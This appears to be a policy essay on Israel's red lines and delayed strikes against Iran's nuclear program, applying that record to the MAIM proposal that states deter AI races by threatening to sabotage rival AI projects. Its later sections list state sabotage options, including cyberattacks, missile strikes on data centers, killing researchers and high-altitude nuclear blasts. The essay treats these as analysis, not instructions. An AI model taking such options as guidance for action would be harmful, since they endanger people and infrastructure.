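The official whom the BBC quoted in June 2025, during the first war, did not object to a peaceful program if the enrichment took place in another country. The July list comes from The Yeshiva World's *ISRAEL’S RED LINES*, which says that officials called removing the uranium nonnegotiable. The September warning came from a source who spoke to the Saudi network Al-Hadath, according to The Yeshiva World's *ISRAEL WARNS IRAN*. It appeared amid reports that Iran was rebuilding but gave no quantity, enrichment level or site. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel reportedly plans strike on Iran as regime rebuilds nuclear program*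 quotes the same promise to strike if Tehran crosses "any of the red lines". Because an anonymous threat is easy to drop later, the September warning commits Israel to less than Netanyahu's 2012 speech did.

Removing the uranium is also a different kind of demand from the 2012 line, which Iran could respect by doing nothing more than it was already doing. Iran was in breach of the 2026 line as soon as Netanyahu announced it, and to comply it would have to publicly hand over its most valuable bargaining chip.

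Regional officials told the Associated Press in 2026 that Iran had offered to dilute some of its highly enriched uranium and send the rest to a third country, according to Adevărul's *Iranul amenință că va îmbogăți uraniu la nivel militar*. If so, two wars and a blockade had produced an offer that years of speeches had not. But in May two senior Iranian sources said the new supreme leader had ordered that the uranium stay in the country. According to the Greek news site Enikos, Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's security council, said in November that not a particle would leave. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi also called keeping the uranium in Iran a red line, according to JNS's *Iran’s top diplomat sets ‘red lines’ on uranium stockpile*, though he thought the two sides could find "a formula".

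Netanyahu has made it harder for Iran to see what it would gain by agreeing. In October 2026 he said there was "only one way" to remove the nuclear threat for good, which was to overthrow the regime, according to JNS's *Iranian regime will ‘return and metastasize’ as long as it survives*. A government has little reason to give up its uranium if it expects its enemy to seek its overthrow anyway. The threats also give Iran an excuse to keep inspectors out. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that Iran told the IAEA talks on restarting inspections couldn't resume while Trump was publicly threatening its nuclear sites. Iran was restricting inspectors long before those threats.

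### Netanyahu's lost majority

Netanyahu's bloc won 53 of the 120 seats in the election of 27 October 2026, down from 68 at its peak in the previous parliament, according to PBS News' *Netanyahu’s party claims Israeli election 'stolen' as results show him losing majority* (2026). The result wasn't a clear verdict on his Iran policy, because the parties were also fighting over military service for ultra-Orthodox men and an inquiry into the Hamas attack of October 2023. At most, it shows that two wars with Iran didn't win him enough votes to keep his majority.

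The defeat has made his latest threats harder to interpret. In late November he was pushing for an immediate return to war, and his opponents thought he wanted to stop his rival Gadi Eisenkot from forming a government, according to The Irish Times' *Will Netanyahu be forced from power?* (2026). Israeli media disagree about how far he has persuaded Trump. The public broadcaster Kan called Trump reluctant to attack. Channel 14 reported that the two governments differ only over the size of the attack, according to Weiss (2026), in *Israel on high alert over Iran*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said in mid-November that economic pressure made further military action unnecessary, which fits Kan's account better.

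Eisenkot, a former army chief, was close to forming a government on 3 December, according to The Straits Times' *Gadi Eisenkot on cusp of new Israel government after torpedo attempt backfires*. RMF24's *Były szef Mosadu wzywa do wojny z Iranem* reports that he sees no immediate threat from Iran requiring action before a new government takes office, but calls the 440 kilograms of enriched uranium the greatest danger. Israel will probably keep demanding the uranium's removal after Netanyahu leaves office, though Eisenkot seems in less of a hurry to go to war over it.

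## What can a rival infer from a threat carried out years late?

A country that has been threatened for years without being attacked can infer little about its future safety unless the reasons for the delay will last. Israel held back from attacking Iran mainly because it feared the consequences, and it attacked less than nine months after killing Hezbollah's leader. Iran could infer from the years without an attack that attacking was unattractive to Israel at the time, but it could infer very little about how Israel would behave once that changed.

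Political scientists disagree about whether governments consider past behavior at all when judging how likely a rival is to carry out a threat. This perceived likelihood is called the threat's credibility.

### Do governments judge a threat by the threatener's record?

During the Cold War, Thomas Schelling argued that if a country backed down in one place, it would invite challenges elsewhere. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, tested this idea on 2,332 militarized disputes between 1816 and 2001, which ranged from threats of force to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they checked whether one had started a dispute with the other. They counted a country's reputation as bad if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and as good if it had fought and won. A reputation counted fully the following year, then faded by a tenth each year. They didn't score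 compromises and stalemates, because observers could read those either way.

Researchers found that a country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that hadn't yielded for ten years, after allowing for military power, distance, alliances and how often it got into disputes. Countries that had played no part in the original dispute also learned from it, but their chance of starting a challenge rose by only about 60 percent. A country that hadn't won a fight in ten years was 50 percent more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before.

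Daryl Press thinks leaders judge a threat by the threatener's present power and interests rather than its past behavior. A threat is believable if the threatener is strong enough to carry it out and has enough at stake. For his 2001 doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?*, he searched American and British archives for how leaders had judged Soviet threats over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. The Soviets repeatedly made threats and backed down, yet their credibility grew. In *The Credibility of Power* (2004), Press found a similar pattern in 1930s Germany, whose leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favored the Allies and dismissed them once it favored Germany.

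In *Reputation and international politics*, Mercer draws on social psychology and crises before the First World War to argue that leaders attribute an adversary's retreat to its circumstances but its firmness to its character. On this view, Israel could have earned a reputation with Iran for attacking, but hardly one for bluffing.

The Soviet case is the closest to Israel's because it concerns threats that lapsed. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's figures don't directly apply, since a government that lets its own deadline pass hasn't yielded to anyone's demand. But Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo do have a good reply to Press, which is that leaders in a crisis may not mention an opponent's record because they have already used it to decide how much the opponent cares. Press himself noticed that the same leaders who ignore an enemy's record take great care to protect their own, in a passage quoted in The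 American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”*, and critics of reputation have trouble explaining this.

The best examples in Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's *What American Credibility Myth?* (2016) are of leaders who judged a rival by its record before a crisis. Argentina's foreign minister concluded from Suez in 1956, and later Rhodesia, that Britain would negotiate over the Falkland Islands. Saddam Hussein noted that the Americans had left Lebanon after losing some marines, and he doubted that they would accept the losses needed to overthrow him. But Britain fought for the islands in 1982, and the Americans overthrew Saddam in 2003, so the examples also show the risk of reasoning this way.

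### What do the theories predict for Iran?

If Iran judged Israel by its record, it should have been most careful soon after Israel had acted and bolder as the warnings accumulated. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. Scored as a victory under Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's rule, that raid still counts for 0.6 in 2012 and for nothing from 2018 on. This is only an illustration, because their data end in 2001. Iran kept its stock of 20 percent enriched uranium gas below 200 kilograms in 2013 and began enriching to 60 percent in 2021, which is the order the theory predicts.

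Press's theory fits those years about as well. From 2021 to 2023 Hezbollah was intact and Washington opposed an attack, so Iran had good reason to feel safe whatever it thought of Israel's record. The theories differ more about what came next. By Press's reasoning, Iran should have become much more cautious from late 2024, as its defenses and allies weakened.

The evidence on this is mixed. Iran reportedly accepted talks partly because it feared war with the United States, but it was also producing uranium enriched to 60 percent faster than ever and dismissed the warnings of June 2025 as propaganda. Its leaders seem to have relied on the balance of power to judge whether Israel could attack, and on the outcome of earlier alarms to judge whether it was about to.

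### What if the chance of attack is constant?

In the simplest model of a threat carried out late, the threatener is equally likely to attack in any month. If the average delay is T years, the probability of an attack within t years is 1 − e^(−t/T). In the table, T is the delay Iran experienced, counted from four starting points.

| Counting from | Years until the attack | Chance of attack within two years |
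|---|---|---|
| Netanyahu's UN speech, September 2012 | 12.7 | 15% |
| Iran starts enriching to 60 percent, April 2021 | 4.2 | 38% |
| Iran crosses Netanyahu's line as usually read, early 2022 | about 3.3 | 45% |
| Israel kills Hezbollah's leader, September 2024 | 0.7 | 94% |

The answer therefore depends on which line you count from, and the model provides no basis for choosing one. The table has no row for Gallant's 90 percent line because Iran is not known to have crossed it.

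One case is also too few to estimate T, the average delay, precisely. If T were 3.4 years, a wait of 12.7 years or more would still happen one time in 40. If T were about 500 years, an attack within 12.7 years would also happen one time in 40. By the usual statistical standard, the delay since 2012 is compatible with any average between those two, so the chance of an attack within two years could be anywhere from under 1 percent to 44 percent. Counting from April 2021 gives a range of about 1 to 83 percent.

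### What if it depends on fear of retaliation?

A constant chance of attack also describes Israel poorly, since its ministers balked at a strike in 2011 because they expected rocket fire in return. In a better model, the chance is close to zero while the attacker fears retaliation and high once that fear has gone.

Suppose that in 2012 Iran thought it equally likely that Israel was serious and that it was bluffing and would never attack. Twelve years then pass quietly. (The rates that follow are invented to show the reasoning.)

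If an Israel that meant its threat would have the same chance of attacking each year, and would wait four years on average, it had only a 5 percent chance of going twelve years without attacking. After twelve years without an attack, Iran should be about 95 percent sure that Israel is bluffing, and should put the chance of an attack in the coming year at about 1 percent.

Now suppose that a serious Israel attacks at a rate of only 2 percent a year while it fears Hezbollah, and after one year on average once it doesn't. It would have had a 79 percent chance of not attacking in those twelve years, so Iran's belief that Israel is serious should fall only from 50 to 44 percent. If Hezbollah then collapses, the chance of an attack in the coming year jumps to about 28 percent.

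Anyone can make a model like this fit by choosing the moment of the switch afterwards. Some independent evidence supports it. Netanyahu ordered preparations within weeks of Hezbollah's collapse, and a second attack followed within nine months of the first, while Iran was still weak. But several obstacles weakened at about the same time, including Iran's air defenses and American opposition, so one case can't show which mattered most.

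A long period without an attack can also mean that a nuclear program is safe. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists governments that seriously considered bombing a nuclear program and never did. Kennedy considered attacking China's, and American officials were ready to risk war with North Korea in 1994. Both times, the United States held back partly because of the expected military consequences. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant, then called it off at the last minute. China, North Korea and Pakistan all went on to build bombs, which made attacking them even more dangerous. Iran, by contrast, depended heavily for its protection on an ally's rockets, which Israel could destroy separately.

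### What should the target watch?

A target in Iran's position should watch what deters the attacker. For Iran, this meant Hezbollah's rockets, its own air defenses, how many of its missiles got through, and whether Washington would object. The small damage Iran's missiles did in October 2024 was a stronger sign that Israel might attack than any speech.

Outsiders could see the change six months before the attack. In December 2024, *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme* (Messmer, 2024) said that Israel "may have the upper hand" but advised against using it. *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (Berenji, 2025) describes the June attack as preventive war, in which a state attacks while its enemy is weak instead of waiting for the danger to grow.

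The risk of attack is therefore highest when the target has just lost its protection and begun to rebuild it, as Iran had with its air defenses by the spring of 2025. Iran could hardly have left them unrepaired, but it could have treated the months of repair as the most dangerous. Military exercises and angry speeches are much less reliable signs of an attack, since Israel held many exercises and made many such speeches in 2012 but did not attack.

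### Do public deadlines predict an attack?

Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without setting a public deadline for either. Fuhrmann calls each raid a "bolt from the blue".

Israel did have a deadline in the Syrian case, but kept it private. Wertman (2022), in *When Israel Destroyed Syria’s Nuclear Reactor*, recounts how Mossad hacked a Syrian official's computer in Vienna in March 2007 and found proof of the reactor. The army wanted to strike by September or October, before the reactor started up, because bombing a working one could contaminate the Euphrates. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President Bush to bomb it, and Bush declined in July. In early September an American journalist asked the Israeli embassy in Washington about a Syrian reactor. Israeli ministers feared that Syria would learn the reactor had been discovered and protect the site, so they approved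 the attack on 5 September, less than six months after Mossad found the proof, and aircraft took off that night.

Barak, who had become defense minister that June, argued for waiting and suggested that Israel could bomb the reactor even after it started. Four years later he warned that Israel would soon lose its chance to strike in Iran.

Syria fits the two-rate model poorly, because Israel attacked even though it feared a war. Syria had missiles, chemical weapons and a border with Israel. Yadlin (2018), in *The Begin Doctrine*, says Israel's silence reduced the danger by giving President Assad "room for denial". PBS's *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007* reports that the briefing before the mission included an order not to attribute the attack to Israel. Israel admitted the attack only in 2018. A public deadline would have made this silence impossible. Iraq fits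 the model better because, by Yadlin's account, it was busy fighting Iran and had no missiles that could reach Israel.

Yadlin also points out that Israel had to hit a reactor before it became "hot", while enrichment plants have no such moment. Olmert's government therefore couldn't let its date slip by much. Iran could spread out, hide and bury its enrichment plants, and Israel's dates for Iran were estimates that it could revise.

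Israel did not attack when its dated warnings of 2011 and 2012 expired, and it set no deadline before its attacks of 1981, 2007 and 2025. The nearest exception is Trump's 60-day ultimatum to Iran, but Israel had wanted to strike before it ran out. A plausible reason for the pattern is that a government planning an attack needs surprise, while one that wants sanctions or an ally's help needs publicity. In a later interview for *Restraining an Ally*, the American ambassador said that in 2012, while Israel was talking openly about Iran, he believed a real attack might come with "not more than an hour or two's notice".

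This sample is small, and it is biased because a deadline that frightens the target into compliance leaves no attack to count, and outsiders don't know how many secret plans Israel has dropped. Still, Israel's public dates were wrong each time as forecasts of an attack, and the attack in 2025 showed that their passing had not ended the threat.

### Can a late attack succeed if the threat failed?

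A threat deters if the target could go ahead but decides not to. Israel failed to deter Iran from building up its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Israel's attack in June 2025 could at best make up for that failure by leaving Iran unable to go ahead even if it wanted to.

Even a prompt attack may not deter. The best-studied example is Iraq's program after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* argues from Iraqi sources that the bombing forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also triggered a secret weapons program where none had existed. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, also doubts that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by much.

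Yadlin replies that neither Iraq nor Syria got a bomb, and that the delays were much longer than any technical estimate would have predicted. He is right about the outcome, but he attributes much of it to the 2003 Iraq war and the Syrian civil war, which Israel's raids didn't cause. If Braut-Hegghammer is correct, by 1991 Iraq had made up most of the time it lost to the raid.

The 1981 raid and the Begin Doctrine should also have warned other governments. Syria built a reactor anyway and hid it, and Iran chose centrifuges and put many of them underground. Israel's record seems to have influenced how these governments built their programs more than whether they did. (Some other government may have been frightened out of starting one, but that would be very hard to detect.)

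The attack of June 2025 should make Israel's next threat easier to believe. But Berenji warned in September 2025 that the attack had damaged Iran's trust in negotiations, and that Iran might conclude it had been a mistake to stop short of a bomb. A threat gives the target a reason to comply only if the target expects compliance to keep it safe, and an attack during negotiations weakens that expectation.

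## What does the record imply for threats to strike AI projects?

Some researchers think the United States and China could keep each other from racing to build very powerful AI by threatening to wreck each other's projects. The Iranian case suggests that such threats would be hard to enforce and easy to disbelieve, even if the governments making them were serious. It is a poorer guide to whether an attack would follow, because the United States and China have nuclear weapons and Iran had none.

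### What MAIM proposes

The best-known version of the idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might invent weapons fast enough to dominate everyone else, and might even be able to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals couldn't trust such a state to hold back, so they would sabotage its project before it was finished.

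Hendrycks's example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. Each generation could speed up the next, and a lead of a few months might become too large for anyone to close. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) distinguishes this from current practice, where AI assists human researchers.

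The threatened sabotage would start with hidden interference in training, the long computing job that produces an AI model. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centers, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists in more detail what China might do to the United States, including hiring criminals to cut cables, killing leading researchers and, at the extreme, exploding nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the country.

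Hendrycks and his coauthors expect this prospect to produce restraint. Data centers are large and easy to find, so each side could wreck the other's. A government that expects sabotage before it can finish has less reason to race and more reason to negotiate limits and inspections. The gradual escalation also gives it several chances to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM would need to hold for only some years, until states could agree on something more stable.

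MAIM relies on threats to attack first, rather than to retaliate as in nuclear deterrence, so Hendrycks and Khoja liken it to American "preemption" of Iran's nuclear program. They don't develop the comparison, and their critics barely mention Iran except for Stuxnet. Most of the parallels below are inferences from the Iranian record, not arguments either side has made.

### Has any government made such a threat?

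No government seems to have publicly named a stage of AI development at which it would attack another country's project. The closest thing to a declared red line concerns the military use of AI. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in China in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The written statements from the talks don't mention this agreement, and no threat accompanied it.

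In September, the United States and China did at least announce a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their official texts are almost identical (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Bessent also expects the two sides to share methods of testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

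Neither the American nor the Chinese government sounds about to limit AI development. Trump wrote that month that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", while China's foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Republic World's *WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!*. American policy may become clearer in 2027. Trump has created a Super Intelligence Force with 120 days to recommend a federal role, reportedly including how Washington should respond to AI incidents, according to Wasinger and Yang's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (2026).

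American researchers have begun to ask when an attack might make sense. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington research group CNAS, recommends an exercise to work out when and how the United States might try to block Chinese work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks. The passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describe missiles and bombs as the "most dangerous" option, though the headline presents the recommendation as a call to bomb China. The United States could hardly announce a red line before deciding when and how it would act.

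Other proposals would have the United States threaten anyone who attacks an AI project. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says the lack of a strategy for deterring theft and sabotage is a significant gap, and recommends a short public warning backed by a detailed secret plan. Baum and colleagues made a similar suggestion in 2022, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). If the United States adopted such a policy, a Chinese threat to sabotage American AI would be less believable.

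### Where would the red line be?

Critics of MAIM think its biggest weakness is the lack of a usable red line. The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would rather see governments forestall advanced AI altogether. Its paper *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions for deterrence, three of which concern the red line. The target must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the line, the threatener must be able to monitor it, and both must know where it is.

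MIRI objects that by the time AI systems are doing all the research, it is almost too late to react. It sees only a short step from letting AI write software by itself to using the result to build, for example, a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. An earlier line would be hard to draw because AI abilities tend to improve together, so training a model to program better also makes it more useful for AI research. Developers also can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can add abilities after training it.

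Uranium enrichment is much simpler than AI development. Iran chose an enrichment level and set up its cascades to reach it, and inspectors measured the product. AI developers find out what a model can do by testing it after they have built it.

AI research could also become automated so gradually that no single step justified an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, call this the "salami slicing problem". Iran's moves to 20 percent enrichment and then to 60 percent were obvious steps, and Israel still let it take both. If the automated share of a rival's research rose gradually, a government would have even less to justify an attack.

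Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Delaney adds that Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but is probably still more careful than it would be if nobody ever shot one down.

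Vague threats can deter, but the fact that other countries have left the power grid alone is weak evidence of this. They may have had different reasons, just as Iran may have had other reasons for keeping its stock of 20 percent uranium gas low in 2013. Israel's vagueness also had a drawback. No Israeli leader declared 60 percent enrichment off limits in advance, and Iran went ahead with it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" wouldn't work, and they want governments to clarify their lines in continuing talks. Israel and Iran never had such talks, so their case doesn't test this part of the proposal. The new US–China dialogue could test it, if the two governments were willing to discuss sabotage there.

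Hendrycks and Khoja also say that if talking fails, the target would learn from early sabotage that it had crossed a line. Elsewhere in the same essay, they say MAIM doesn't depend on the target knowing who attacked it. It's hard to see how an anonymous attack could communicate a red line. It can slow a project and worry its owners, but they can't tell from it what to stop doing. The covert campaign against Iran didn't make that clear either, even after Iran had worked out who was behind it.

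### Who would do the measuring?

For years Israel, Iran and the United States could all base their arguments on the IAEA's count of Iran's enriched uranium in kilograms. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. They worry that two states could each think they had the stronger AI and go to war expecting to win. A state might also not know that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems.

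Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to verify where data centers and chips are, and to inspect them with the help of AI. They think the threat of sabotage would push rivals into accepting this. MIRI calls the argument circular, because a state can't make the threat unless it can already see what it is asking to inspect. The Iranian case supports MIRI's objection. Iran let inspectors in under a treaty it had joined long before Israel drew any red lines, so Israel didn't need threats to get a measure of Iran's enrichment. After years of threats and then an attack, Israel has less information than it started with.

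MIRI's alternative is to draw lines much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power in data centers, both of which are fairly easy to see. Netanyahu also chose an early, visible line in 2012, and MIRI's approach has the same drawbacks. Such a line would apply to harmless projects as well as dangerous ones (MIRI accepts that it would delay some benefits of AI). It would also miss improvements that get more out of the same chips, as the 2012 line missed Iran's new centrifuges.

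### How long is 50 months in AI?

Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 percent for about 50 months when Israel attacked. A recent estimate is that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double about twelve times in 50 months, so AI that could do a one-hour task at the start could do one of about 4,096 hours, or two working years, by the end.

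This is an illustration, not a forecast. The pace may not last four years, and at half the speed there would be only about six doublings, an increase of about 75 times. To check the result, testers would need tasks that take people years. A state's power also doesn't grow in proportion to the length of the tasks its AI can do.

The choice of interval matters even more than the growth rate. The table applies the four-month rate to several delays in Israel's record.

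| From | To | Months | Doublings | Task length multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran starts enriching to 60 percent, April 2021 | Attack of June 2025 | 50 | 12.5 | about 5,800 |
| Iran's 60 percent stock passes one bomb's worth, May 2022 | Attack of June 2025 | 37 | about 9 | about 600 |
| Israel kills Hezbollah's leader, September 2024 | Attack of June 2025 | 8.5 | about 2 | about 4 |
| Mossad finds proof of Syria's reactor, March 2007 | Attack of September 2007 | under 6 | under 1.5 | under 3 |
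| Netanyahu's demands of January 2026 | War of February 2026 | under 2 | under 0.5 | under 1.5 |

The longer delays mostly show how long Israel was unwilling to attack. The shorter ones are better evidence of how fast a government can act once it has decided it must. An AI developer who expects a rival to wait 50 months is assuming that the rival will stay unwilling to attack.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis argues that a recursion could be over in days or weeks, which would make even Israel's pace in Syria too slow. They reply that most projections have it taking months to years to produce superintelligence. If it took two years, a government that acted as fast as Israel did in Syria would have plenty of time, but one that waited as long as Israel did with Iran would be far too late.

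Delay also hurt Israel less than it might hurt a government worried about AI. Between May 2022 and June 2025, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent grew tenfold, but Israel lost only a few days of warning. AI development has no known point after which further progress shortens warning time so little.

### What would an attack destroy?

On 1 March, the second day of the 2026 war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026) describes this as the first time any country deliberately targeted commercial data centers in wartime. A third center, in Bahrain, was also damaged, though it is less clear that Iran was aiming at it. Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage, according to Forever Wars' *When The War Goes AI, The Data Centers Will Be Targets*.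 On 3 April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abu Dhabi, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026). Analysts cited by The Washington Times (2026) say the United States also attacked data centers.

At least one writer, Kutuzov, has linked Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers to MAIM, but Iran wasn't enforcing a limit on anyone's AI development. The Guards said the centers supported enemy military and intelligence work, according to Cobb County Courier's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, though American rules normally require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on American bases. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) thinks Iran wanted to make people hesitate to build AI infrastructure in the Gulf, and that it failed.

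The strikes do support one of MAIM's premises, that data centers are exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja say the centers are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), experts say that centers in the United States could be vulnerable too, and that the Pentagon would have little spare capacity to replace them in a war.

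Destroying a data center doesn't necessarily destroy the AI. Training produces a set of numbers called model weights, which developers can store as files and copy. Iran could move or hide the 440 kilograms of enriched uranium, but it couldn't copy it. If an AI developer keeps its weights in several places, an attacker can hit every building it knows of and still leave the model intact.

MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it. Developers watch training closely, so they would probably notice interference and go back to the last good version. In exercises where teams played the United States and China, they often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly, although the researchers reporting this admit the sample is limited. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country can rebuild data centers or train its models elsewhere.

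MIRI may be underrating the damage from a strike, because model weights are of little use without computers. A small hidden plant could finish enriching Iran's surviving uranium, but running a leading model at scale, or training its successor, takes many advanced chips. Writing about theft, Delaney says China might not be able to compete even with the same models as the United States, because it has less computing power. Hendrycks and Khoja say powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. An attack that destroyed data centers and cut off replacements might set a project back further than the 2025 strikes set back an Iranian bomb.

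A rival could also steal a model's weights, since they can be copied. Wildeford and Delaney think theft could keep China competitive and so give it less reason to attack. CNAS likewise says the United States should prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. Israel had no equivalent option, because matching Iran's progress wouldn't have made an Iranian bomb less dangerous to Israel.

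MAIM also relies on both sides remaining vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. For people who favor MAIM, Delaney suggests building data centers far from other important sites and not adopting the strongest level of cybersecurity. Iran responded to threats by putting plants inside mountains, and Israel then couldn't destroy Fordow by itself. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the time and cost of protection to discourage AI developers, who would fall behind their rivals while building it. Iran accepted similar delays and costs, but it wasn't in a race with a rival.

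### Would a nuclear power attack another?

Israel attacked Iran only after it had severely weakened Hezbollah, whose rockets it feared most. China can't disable the American nuclear arsenal beforehand, and the United States can't safely assume it could disable China's. Wildeford and Delaney point to a 2018 American policy review that left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide to risk American dominance through AI rather than a nuclear war.

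Delaney nevertheless puts the chance of the whole MAIM dynamic at about 25 percent, the product of three estimates. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If those attacks happened, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The estimates are personal judgments, and he treats them as largely independent.

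The Iranian record suggests that Delaney's 60 percent chance of a Chinese attack is too high. Israeli leaders believed that an Iranian bomb could destroy their country, yet they waited four years after Iran reached 60 percent enrichment, largely because they feared retaliation far smaller than a nuclear strike. On the other hand, most of Delaney's options are milder than Israel's open attack, and governments already use cyberattacks routinely.

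Nuclear deterrence would be a less reliable restraint if AI threatened to undermine it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) says that rivals may fear the United States would use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if nobody knows whether that is technically possible. A government that expected its arsenal to stop working would face a closing window, like the one Barak described in 2011, and would have to act while it could still retaliate. Delaney and the political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, both doubt that even an early superintelligence could neutralize a large arsenal. If they are right, the strongest reason for attacking a rival's project is much weaker.

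Israel also depended on the United States for bombs that could reach Fordow, and American opposition helped restrain it for years. The United States and China could each launch a cyberattack on the other without another country's permission, so one likely cause of delay, which was also a useful restraint, would be absent.

### What could an AI developer conclude?

An AI developer could conclude from Iran's case that it would finish before anyone stopped it. Israel's delays were long compared with the pace of AI development, and its red lines allowed most of what Iran wanted to do. An American or Chinese project would also be protected by nuclear weapons, which Iran lacked. A developer that reasoned this way would respond to a threat by going faster, so a threat meant to slow the AI race would speed it up.

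Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argue that a state loses essentially the same thing by halting a project as by being attacked, "loss of the program", so it might as well carry on and hope. Iran's experience suggests that the two outcomes can differ a lot. It got relief from sanctions when it accepted limits in 2013 and 2015, but when it was attacked in 2025 it lost its centrifuges, senior scientists and more than 1,000 lives. Stopping was better for Iran when the other side offered something in return. Delaney thinks China might make such an offer, by limiting its own AI if the United States slowed down too.

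Finishing an AI project also might not protect its developer right away. CNAS argues that AGI wouldn't automatically make a state dominant, because the state would still have to turn it into wealth or weapons and might not always succeed. In 2025 Iran was within a week of enriching uranium to weapons grade, but it had no weapon to deter an attack. An AI project could be most exposed just after its breakthrough, when rivals knew about it and the developer hadn't yet used it to build new defenses.

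The other possible conclusion is that years without an attack offer no protection, because the conditions that prevented one can change in months. Delaney notes that attacks on American data centers would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. On a smaller scale, Amazon's data centers in the Gulf became targets as soon as a war began over something else. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to shift as well, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

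That shift may never happen. Wildeford and Delaney observe that training AI is now considered normal, while firing missiles at data centers is considered unacceptable. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to follow the path of other "non-kinetic" technologies, which would make nuclear history a poor guide. But Iran's leaders also relied on assumptions about what their enemies would consider acceptable, and wrongly assumed that nobody would attack two days before a round of talks.

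A developer that expects the dangerous stage to last a few weeks has some reason to think it could finish before a strike. If that stage lasts several years, the developer is betting, much as Iran did, that no strike will come in that time.

### The temptation to strike early

If the target expects to finish first, the threatener has to act soon or accept that the threat has failed. Barak used this logic to argue against waiting for Iran to decide to build a bomb, and the pace of AI development strengthens it. Rehman and colleagues warn of premature attacks based on poor intelligence about a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility would push states toward early or mistaken escalation, but they blame the race itself and think inspections and agreed steps of escalation would reduce the danger. Rendall and colleagues note that even an unfounded fear of a first strike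 could make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis.

If Israel had followed Barak's logic in 2011 or 2012, it would have gone to war over an Iranian bomb. In March 2025, American intelligence still judged that Iran hadn't decided to build one. A government worried about AI couldn't assume that waiting would do as little harm as it did to Israel, but it would find it just as hard to tell a project that was about to become dangerous from one that wasn't.

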